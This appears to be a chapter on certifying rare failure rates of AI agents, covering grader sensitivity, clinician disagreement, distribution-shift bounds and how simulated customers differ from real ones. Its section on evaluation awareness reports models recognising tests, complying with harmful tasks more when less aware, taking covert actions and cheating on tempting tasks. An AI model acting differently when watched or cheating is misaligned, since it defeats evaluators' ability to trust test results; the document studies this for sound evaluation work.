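A capable grader helps little if its findings don't affect the test result. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Human review of 100 test conversations found 23 defects, but the automatic check that decides whether a conversation passes had flagged none of them. When the check flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives zero or a negative number, so it can't recover the true rate.

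The language-model grader had in fact noticed many problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the pass check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and never used the notes. The developer therefore has to measure the sensitivity of the whole process, including the step that turns a grader's comments into a verdict. (Programs that check whether an order was completed have a different weakness, since their verdicts may not match customers' own judgments.)

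Human reviewers miss failures as well. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Only 8 conversations were in both sets, so the second reviewer missed almost half of those the first had found.

### When clinicians disagree

So far, we have treated the clinicians' verdicts as correct, but clinicians often disagree. In its October 2025 evaluations, OpenAI found that experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If two clinicians disagree on a quarter of responses, the failure rates they report could differ by up to 25 percentage points. Clinicians probably disagree less about ordinary conversations, because OpenAI chose difficult ones for its evaluations.

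*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 responses on eight five-point scales. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed especially widely on responses about suicide and self-harm.

Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different standards. One began by asking whether a response could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help. The third gave high marks for boundaries only if the model reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The first psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4 for boundaries, and the third gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two ratings gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view.

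Reviewers agree more when the questions are clearer. Bentley and colleagues gave their clinicians a 30-item form describing which behaviors earned each rating, and reliability was 0.77. In the Ash audit, reviewers agreed in 97% of cases on narrower questions, such as whether the user mentioned self-harm and whether Ash offered crisis resources. But agreement about whether an agent followed a rule doesn't show that the rule is right. A clinician may agree that the agent gave a hotline number and still think it handled the conversation badly.

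A certificate has to state whose judgment defines a failure. Suppose three clinicians review 10,000 conversations. If all three must agree that a conversation is a failure, there is 1 failure. If two must agree, there are 5, and if one clinician's judgment is enough, there are 20. The observed failure rate is therefore 0.01%, 0.05% or 0.2%. More tests would make each estimate more precise but would not make them converge.

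For severe harm, the cautious choice is to count a failure if any clinician sees one. The developer could also issue two certificates, one with a very low tolerated rate for failures that all the clinicians recognize and one with a higher rate for failures that only some recognize.

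## What happens to a guarantee when test users differ from real users?

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 simulated crisis conversations, clinicians read every one, and nobody finds a failure. The zero-failure rule then puts the failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. But the bound covers only conversations the simulator can produce, because the developer sampled only from those. It applies to real users only as far as their conversations resemble the simulated ones, and running more simulated tests doesn't show how close that resemblance is.

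### Four ways tests differ from real use

Statisticians call any difference between test conversations and those after release a distribution shift. One kind is a difference in the mix of situations, such as VERA-MH's large share of high-risk personas. Engineers who test self-driving cars have the same problem. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, point out that the same driving software can score differently on two sets of roads just because other cars cut in more often on one of them.

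Real users may also behave differently from simulated ones in the same situation. A simulated user whose instructions mention suicidal thoughts will probably bring them up at some point, but a real user who came for help with a cover letter might hint at them only once and leave when the letter is finished. The next section covers experiments that have measured such differences.

The agent's tools and data can differ too. A test version of a booking system may always respond, while the real one sometimes times out. A test account usually has no history, but a real user may have talked to the agent for months.

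Finally, the agent may act differently if it recognizes a test. It can only recognize one from something in its input, so this problem always starts with one of the other differences. But recognition can make a trivial detail matter. An email address ending in "example.com" would hardly affect how well an agent handles a request, unless the agent takes it as a sign that nothing real is at stake.

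### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between simulated and real conversations is the largest gap in how often any one feature occurs in them. A feature can be anything about a conversation, including a combination of details. If a third of simulated users in crisis are at high risk but only 5% of real ones are, the distance is at least 28 percentage points. It is 0 if simulated and real conversations follow exactly the same distribution, and 1 if they have nothing in common. As a formula,

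distance = ½ × Σ |real share of x − simulated share of x|, summed over all possible conversations x

Containing a failure is also a feature of a conversation, so its frequency cannot differ by more than the distance:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + distance

In the running example, suppose the simulator reproduces 95% of real crisis conversations perfectly, but in the other 5% the user switches between two languages, which the simulated users never do. The distance is then 5%, and the upper bound for real users is 0.1% + 5%, or 5.1%. The assistant could be failing about 765 of its 15,000 users in crisis each week, instead of 15.

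| Clean simulated tests | Bound for simulated users | Bound for real users |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 5.01% |
| about 300,000 | 0.001% | 5.001% |

Running a hundred times as many tests barely changes the bound for real users, because none of the extra tests involve the missing kind of conversation. A few hundred tests of the right kind would help much more. If the developer found out about the users who switch languages and ran 299 realistic conversations with such users without a failure, their failure rate would be below 1%. The bound for all users would fall from 5.1% to about 0.15%. (Each of the two bounds has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.)

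### Telling simulated conversations from real ones

A developer can't calculate the distance directly, because nobody can list all possible conversations with their probabilities. But a program that tries to tell simulated conversations from real ones can show that the distance is large. On an even mix of the two kinds, its accuracy is

½ + ½ × (share of simulated conversations it labels simulated − share of real conversations it labels simulated)

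The label is another feature of a conversation, so the difference in brackets cannot exceed the distance. It follows that

distance ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

If the program is right 90% of the time, the distance is at least 0.8, so the bound for real users is at least 80.1%, which is too high to be useful. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) uses this relationship to check how closely synthetic data match real data.

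Low accuracy is less informative, because a better program might still find a difference. Only the best possible program's accuracy gives the exact distance. Even a small advantage over guessing can matter. When Lu and colleagues compared two artificial datasets that differed only in one region, their program was right 53.1% of the time, which implies a distance of at least 6.2%, more than in the example with two languages.

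Suppose testing shows a failure rate of at most 0.1% with simulated users. To guarantee at most 0.2% with real users, the total variation distance between simulated and real conversations would have to be at most 0.1%. On an equal mix of the two, the best program for telling them apart would then be right no more than 50.05% of the time. Measuring one program's accuracy that precisely would take almost four million conversations, and the developer still couldn't rule out a better program.

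However, a large distance doesn't prove that the failure rates differ. If every simulated user wrote with perfect punctuation and no real user did, a program could tell their conversations apart perfectly. The distance would then be 1, but the agent might handle both groups equally well. The inequality allows for the worst case, in which the agent fails exactly where the conversations differ.

A developer can check whether a difference in punctuation matters by removing the punctuation from the simulated messages and rerunning the tests. But small effects are hard to detect. By the earlier calculation for comparing two versions, a developer needs about 23,500 conversations with punctuation and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

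*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) derives an error bound for classifiers, such as a detector of suicidal messages. The bound applies only to the classifier under test, and it relies on unlabeled real inputs and an assumption about their correct labels.

### When every real situation appears in the test

A more favorable bound is available if the test includes everything that happens in reality, even in the wrong proportions. Let W be a number such that no conversation is more than W times as likely in reality as in the test. Each possible failure is then at most W times as common in reality, so

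real failure rate ≤ W × simulated failure rate

The table compares the two bounds when the simulated bound is 0.1%. In each row, the conversations are alike except for the difference described.

| Difference between test and reality | Distance | Bound from distance | W | Bound from W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk users are a third of the test but 5% of real users in crisis | 0.283 | 28.4% | 1.43 | 0.14% |
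| One kind of conversation is 0.5% of the test but 5% of reality | 0.045 | 4.6% | 10 | 1% |
| One kind is absent from the test but 5% of reality | 0.05 | 5.1% | no limit | none |
| Simulated users always punctuate perfectly and real users never do | 1 | 100% | no limit | none |

In the first row, W is 1.43 because users at medium or low risk make up 95% of real users in crisis but only two thirds of test users. Including too many high-risk users therefore weakens the bound only slightly. If the test leaves out a group of real users entirely, W has no upper limit.

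With this bound, running more tests does help. If W is 10, the developer can reach a bound of 0.1% for real users with 29,956 clean tests. Raising the underrepresented kind of conversation from 0.5% to 5% of the test would bring W down to 1, and the developer would then need fewer tests to reach the same bound.

W is hard to find because hardly any long conversation occurs twice word for word. The developer therefore has to sort conversations into kinds and compare how common each kind is among simulated and real users. The bound then also depends on the assumption that, within each kind, conversations with simulated users and real users have the same failure rate.

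### Reweighting the tests

If the developer knows how common each kind of user is in reality, they can correct the test results instead of assuming the worst case. They weight each test conversation by the real share of its kind of user divided by that kind's share in the test. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes this as a standard remedy for covariate shift, in which the inputs become more or less common but the outcome for a given input stays the same.

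Reweighting the test conversations can correct the earlier example, in which an agent fails about 0.17% of VERA-MH's at-risk personas but 0.07% of real users in crisis. High-risk users are a third of that test but 5% of real users, so each of their conversations gets a weight of 0.15 and each of the others a weight of 1.425. By the importance sampling formula given earlier, these unequal weights reduce the effective sample size from 3,000 tests to about 2,204.

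The loss is much greater if the test includes too few users of a type that is common in reality. Suppose that 1% of simulated users but 30% of real ones only hint at their distress. The 30 simulated conversations with these users then each get a weight of 30, and the effective sample size falls to about 316. If no test fails, the rule of three would give a bound of about 0.9%.

Even that bound is too low. Thirty clean tests can't rule out a 9.5% failure rate among users who only hint, and these users make up 30% of the real population, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 2.9%. When a few tests have large weights, the developer should calculate the bound for those tests separately instead of relying on the effective sample size.

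Reweighting can't correct for situations that are absent from the test, because there are no results to multiply. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem, since it depends only on the tests the developer ran. It would still be 2,204 in the first example if another 5% of real users switched between languages.

### Estimating how much is missing

A developer can estimate the share of situations that a sample has missed by using the Good-Turing estimate, which is the share of the sample made up of kinds of situation that appear exactly once. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, in the 1940s.

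Suppose clinicians sort a random sample of 1,000 real crisis conversations into kinds, and 50 of the kinds appear only once. Then an estimated 5% (50/1,000) of real crisis conversations are of kinds missing from the sample. This is because, if we set aside each conversation in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other 999, we find no match for 50 of them. The next conversation should therefore have roughly a 5% chance of being of a new kind.

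If the developer writes scenarios for every kind of conversation in the sample, and those scenarios match the real conversations in every other way, the distance in the running example is the remaining 5%. The developer could reduce that share by sampling more real conversations, but not by simulating more.

The estimate is too rough to support a tight bound. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error can be as high as about 0.61/n for a sample of size n. With 1,000 conversations, that is a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points in the worst case would take about 610,000 conversations, or every crisis the assistant in the running example encounters in 41 weeks. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that when the missing share is very small, the estimate can be far off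 relative to that share unless we make assumptions about how common the different kinds are.

The estimate also depends on how finely the clinicians sort the conversations. It is 100% if they treat every conversation as its own kind, and probably zero if they use only three broad kinds.

Applying the method to simulated conversations would only estimate how much of the simulator's own range the developer has yet to see. If the simulator wrote about only five kinds of crisis, the estimate would soon fall to zero. The developer therefore needs a sample of real traffic. If a detector selects that sample, the sample will still leave out the kinds of crisis the detector misses.

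### Can models tell that they are being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues (2025). Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use, and leading models did far better than chance.

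*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with 37 open-weight models, and 24 did better than chance. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in the original experiment.

Some of these models had mostly learned to recognize the format of a test. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which benchmark-style formatting no longer reliably indicated a test. On these prompts, one Gemma 2 model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and the best model reached only 0.622.

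A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it during the test. Evaluators therefore often count how many times a model's written reasoning mentions being tested, but this can miss many cases in which the model recognizes the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests when asked afterward, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

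Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve the problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading a model's internal activity could reliably predict when the sign would appear. Recognition varied between tests. When told that it belonged to the family of models that use the sign, the model added it to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It also added the sign in 14.8% of real conversations, though some of those users may have been testing a chatbot.

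### Does recognizing a test change behavior?

A model's awareness of being tested can change its behavior, but not always in the same direction. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) made three open-weight models more or less likely to reason about being tested. Making Qwen3-32B less aware doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks in realistic settings, so ordinary tests might make that model look safer than it is. In some of the other models, compliance rose when awareness increased.

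Other results are also mixed. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing reasoning about a test changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Nayan and colleagues found that models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. Adding a statement that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and adding one that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Both statements seem to have made the models more careful.

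A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may matter more than its awareness of being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models at OpenAI handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

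*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request if its reasoning treated the request as a test of following instructions rather than of its boundaries. An agent that treats the cover-letter scenario as a writing test might therefore keep improving the letter, while one that suspects a suicide-risk test might ask how the user is feeling.

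Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, and an explicit announcement may have a different effect from a model's own suspicion that it is being tested.

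Developers rarely publish how much a model's failure rate changes when it recognizes a test, which must be known to certify the rate in real use. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic flagged 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 because the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model would otherwise have behaved.

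Without that estimate, a cautious developer can discard the tests that the agent may have recognized. If the agent recognized 43% of 3,000 clean crisis tests and might have behaved well only for that reason, 1,710 tests remain, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.18%. This assumes that the developer can tell which tests the agent recognized and that the rest are still representative. If the agent might have recognized all of them, the tests support no bound. More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that replaying real conversations brought several measures of evaluation awareness much closer to their levels in real use.

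## How closely do simulated customers behave like real ones?

Researchers have begun to measure how simulated users differ from real ones by giving both the same tasks. Most of this work concerns customer service, where a program can check whether the agent changed the right order.

Most of these researchers use *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which the agent works for an online shop or an airline. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and it must follow a written policy. A language model plays the customer and receives a written goal. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but will exchange only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard.

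After the conversation, a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. It also searches the agent's replies for any information the customer was supposed to receive. The agent succeeds only if both checks pass.

### People in place of the simulated customer

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested whether it matters which model plays the customer. They ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four simulated customers, always using GPT-4o as the agent.

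| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The agent was the same in every row, so the range of almost nine points comes from the simulated customers and from chance, which moved some of the rates by three or four points between runs. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a different test of agents that use tools, describes its results as stable because the standard deviation across simulator models was only 2.2 points, but its agent scored 39.2 when GPT-4.1 simulated the user and 44.5 when GPT-5 did.

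Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, to play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. They had first run the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and they picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers on these tasks was therefore 50% by design. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%.

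The difference between the two averages is small, but the differences at individual difficulty levels were larger. Seshadri and colleagues summarize them with a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ w × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated customers|, summed over the difficulty levels

Here w is the share of the human conversations at each level. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded in only 39.0% of conversations with people. These gaps partly cancel out in the overall averages, but the calibration error uses only their sizes, and it was 15.1 points across all six levels.

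Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, so a sixth run with the same simulated customer might well have succeeded. This doesn't explain the gap on the tasks at the 60% level. The average for all retail tasks was 67.8%, so further runs should on average have raised their success rate slightly, rather than lowered it to 39.0%. But each level contains only three tasks, and other tasks might give different gaps.

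The results also depended on who the participants were.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among participants aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that group. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. The study shows that a simulator can be about right for one group and more than ten points too optimistic for another. It can't show how much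 of the difference between the two groups of speakers comes from dialect itself, because it compared white speakers of one dialect with Black speakers of the other.

Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. People were more likely to misunderstand something or carry out only part of their instructions, so tests with simulated customers provide less information about how an agent handles confused customers.

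Errors by the simulated customer matter more in tests for rare failures. In a manual review, *AppWorld-UL* found four incorrect replies among 312 from its simulated user, or 1.3%. Errors at that rate matter little when the agent fails more than half of its tasks. But if errors are independent, about 12% of conversations with ten replies from the simulated user would contain at least one error. A developer looking for failures that occur in one conversation out of 1,000 would have to check whether the agent or the simulated customer had caused each failure.

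### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose models that played customers made the tasks easier, with the agent succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. The simulated customers were more cooperative than people and wrote differently, as these figures for GPT-4o show.

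| Customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are three words or shorter | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three messages, while the participant needed eight.

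Zhou and colleagues combine such comparisons in the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores that runs from 0 to 100. Four scores cover how customers communicate, share information, ask for and give clarification, and react to errors. The fifth measures how closely the simulated customer's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The sixth is 100 minus the calibration error in points.

Each behavior score averages several features. For a feature that has the value M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

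2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

A perfect match scores 100. GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness and about 7 for short messages (2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) = 0.067, or 6.7 out of 100).

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while separate groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other. People therefore resemble each other more than any of the models resembles them, but the gap can't be converted into an error in the failure rate. GPT-4o scored 31.5 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. Yet its calibration error was 9.6 points, slightly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. An agent can apparently be about as successful with a simulated customer who writes unnaturally as with a real one.

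That calibration error is also smaller than the 15.1 points in the earlier study, which used GPT-4o as the simulated customer too. The agents and tasks were different, but some of the improvement may come from how Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks into difficulty levels. They used the agent's average success with all the simulators, so chance results from a single simulator had less influence.

The agent's 63.6% success rate with human participants may be higher than its success rate with real customers. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the role well and answered the survey responsibly. In a check of 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, including six that one of the researchers considered acceptable. A company can't reject customers who explain themselves badly, so the agent might do worse with them than with the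 participants who passed the filter.

### When customers disagree with the database

Participants also rated whether the agent had completed their task, and their ratings often differed from the automatic result. When the program recorded a failure, 70.6% of participants said the agent had succeeded. When it recorded a success, 33% said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded, so participants reported success about equally often in both cases.

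Either the program or the customer can be wrong about whether the agent succeeded. The program accepts only one final database state, so it fails an agent that solves the problem in another acceptable way. It also counts a correct refusal as a success, even though the customer leaves without what they wanted. But a customer may be satisfied because they haven't noticed that the agent refunded the wrong item.

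Replacing the customer's opinion with the simulator's doesn't solve this problem. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey, it rated the agent higher than people did, by 18% of the scale for overall performance and 55% for resemblance to a human representative.

### From ordinary failures to rare ones

The two studies show that simulated customers can make tasks easier or harder than real customers do. Zhou and colleagues found higher success rates with most simulators than with people. Seshadri and colleagues also found higher rates with simulators on moderately difficult tasks, but lower rates on the hardest ones. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed number of points.

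The studies also don't show how to correct a simulated failure rate when failures are rare. In the study with 451 people, the agent failed 36.4% of the time with people and 22.2% with the most lenient simulator, a difference of 14.2 percentage points, or a factor of 1.6. If the same simulator gave a failure rate of 0.1% for some serious mistake, applying that factor would put the rate with people at about 0.16%, while adding the difference would put it at about 14.3%. The experiments don't show which estimate is closer, and the true rate could be far outside this range.

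Neither study was large enough to find out. The 165 tasks with three participants each make 495 conversations. Even if none of them had contained the serious mistake, its rate could have been as high as 0.6%. Confirming that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take 2,995 conversations with people, all free of the mistake. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid $5.33 to $6.50 per conversation in a similar kind of study, *SimulatorArena*. At those prices, the 2,995 conversations would cost between $16,000 and $19,500, which might be affordable for customer service. But the people hired for the test may also differ from customers.

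A simulator can match the overall success rate without reproducing the failures that occur with real users. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares simulated users with the specific people they are supposed to imitate. The success rate with those people was 61%. When Llama played the users, the version given no information about them came closer to that rate than any version designed to imitate individuals. The paper therefore also checks whether the same types of interaction fail, and in the same way.

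Another limitation is that the participants in both τ-bench studies were playing a role. They had no money at stake and were assigned their goals. A real customer may lose patience, decide that a refund isn't worth the trouble, or leave without explanation.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, instead used 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model all the messages so far and asked it to write the customer's next one. A second model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

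The simulated messages overstated interest in buying by an average of 0.09 steps for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 steps for those who didn't. Among customers who didn't pay, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested reduced the average error to about a fifth of its original size. But the difference in error between the two groups hardly changed, because the simulator now understated buyers' interest. Chen concludes that better prompting can't fix the problem.

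That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show some difference between the groups. Chen sorted the conversations by whether the customer later bought, information the simulator couldn't have. Among customers with the same conversation so far, those who later refuse to buy tend to write less interested messages. If a simulator reproduced the full range of possible replies, its messages would therefore seem too interested compared with those of non-buyers, and not interested enough compared with those of buyers. Roughly this pattern appeared after the prompt change.

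The average error before that change is better evidence of a real fault. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time, while real customers did so only 45% of the time. A test with such a simulator would contain too few conversations in which the customer is about to leave, so it would provide little evidence of how the agent handles them.

### Can better instructions make a simulator more realistic?

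The easiest fix is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Ordinary prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite expression | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Customer's words that come in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
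| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| User-Sim Index | not given | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and gave away less information at the start, as intended. But it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. This was one prompt on one model, so a better prompt may exist, but a developer would need human conversations to recognize it.

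Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. Limiting the simulated customer to one or two polite expressions per conversation lowered the success rate from 50.0% to 46.7%, close to the 45.2% for people in the United States. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city in the participants' country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers regrouped the tasks by difficulty after each adjustment to the simulated customer. The politeness limit alone moved 11 of the 18 tasks to another difficulty level.

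### Profiles taken from real conversations

Detailed profiles of individual users have produced better results. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine language models on a math problem or a document. GPT-4o extracted a user profile from each conversation, with details such as what the user already knew, how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. A simulated user then followed the profile in a new conversation, and a language model rated the assistant's performance.

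Ratings from simulated conversations agreed better with people's own ratings when the simulations used profiles. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put everything in the same order, rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for math tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. Simulated users' messages in math tutoring fell from an average of 89.5 words to 23.5, compared with 15.5 for people. The profile-based conversations cost about 10 cents each.

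This is good evidence that profiles help developers compare assistants, but it isn't enough to certify one. The correlations are based on 27 averages, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type, rather than on individual conversations. They also measure only how closely the order of the simulated averages matches the order of the real ones. If three agents failed 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of simulated users but 1%, 2% and 3% of real ones, the correlation would be perfect even though every simulated failure rate was ten times too low. The test was also easier than predicting how new users will behave, because each profile came from the same conversation that was being simulated.

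More detail in a profile can reduce realism. As Dou and colleagues added information beyond interaction style to the profiles, the simulated users became less reliable at following the instructions about how to interact. For math tutoring, a profile that covered only interaction style worked best.

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) wanted profiles that developers could apply to other tasks. They built 7,275 from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, usually with examples from the user's own messages. One profile includes an instruction to show hesitation with "hmm" or "ahh", and others include instructions to leave out punctuation or keep messages very short.

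To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues simulated 600 of the original conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether each simulated user matched the real one in five ways. They removed examples that came from the conversation under test.

| Aspect of the user | Match without a profile | Match with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Language and writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
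| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Way of sharing information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pace and order of requests | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

The profiles made a large difference, but technical knowledge raises the 45.3% average, and it matched about as often without a profile. In each of the other four aspects, the judge saw a mismatch in more than 60% of conversations even with profiles. The same model wrote the profiles, played the users and served as the judge, and Zhu and colleagues report no comparison with human judges for this test.

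Zhu and colleagues then gave randomly chosen profiles to simulated customers in τ-bench. Across six simulator models, the agent's average success rate fell by 3.2 points in airline tasks and 3.5 points in retail tasks. Results for individual simulator models ranged from a 7.3-point rise to a 15.5-point fall. The researchers interpret the average decline as the effect of more realistic users. But they didn't run these tasks with people, so the lower rates could be closer to or further from the agent's success rate with real customers.

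Some of the reported failures point to a problem with the agent, and others to a problem with the simulated customer. In one airline task, the customer wanted to cancel two reservations. A simulated customer with a terse profile asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent canceled four. Real people write such messages, and an agent should ask what they mean. In another task, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without canceling. A simulated customer with a hesitant profile agreed to cancel the first time. The profile had overridden the task, so the result counted as a failure even though the agent may have done nothing wrong.

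Replacing invented descriptions with real examples avoids the problem that different models can turn the same description into very different customers. When told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions such as sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. But WildChat has its own biases, because its users are mostly under 35 and Zhu and colleagues used only English conversations. Someone who types casually to a chatbot may also write differently to an airline that has lost their booking.

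### Models trained to imitate users

Ordinary language models learn to be helpful assistants, which may be why they are so cooperative when they play customers. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that Naous and colleagues instead trained models on the user's side of real conversations. Assistants did substantially worse with these simulated users than with those played by ordinary models.

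A lower success rate doesn't prove that the simulated users are more realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate users or to sound more human, and all four produced success rates below the 63.6% for people. They also scored low on the User-Sim Index, between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. The models were small, so larger ones trained the same way might do better.

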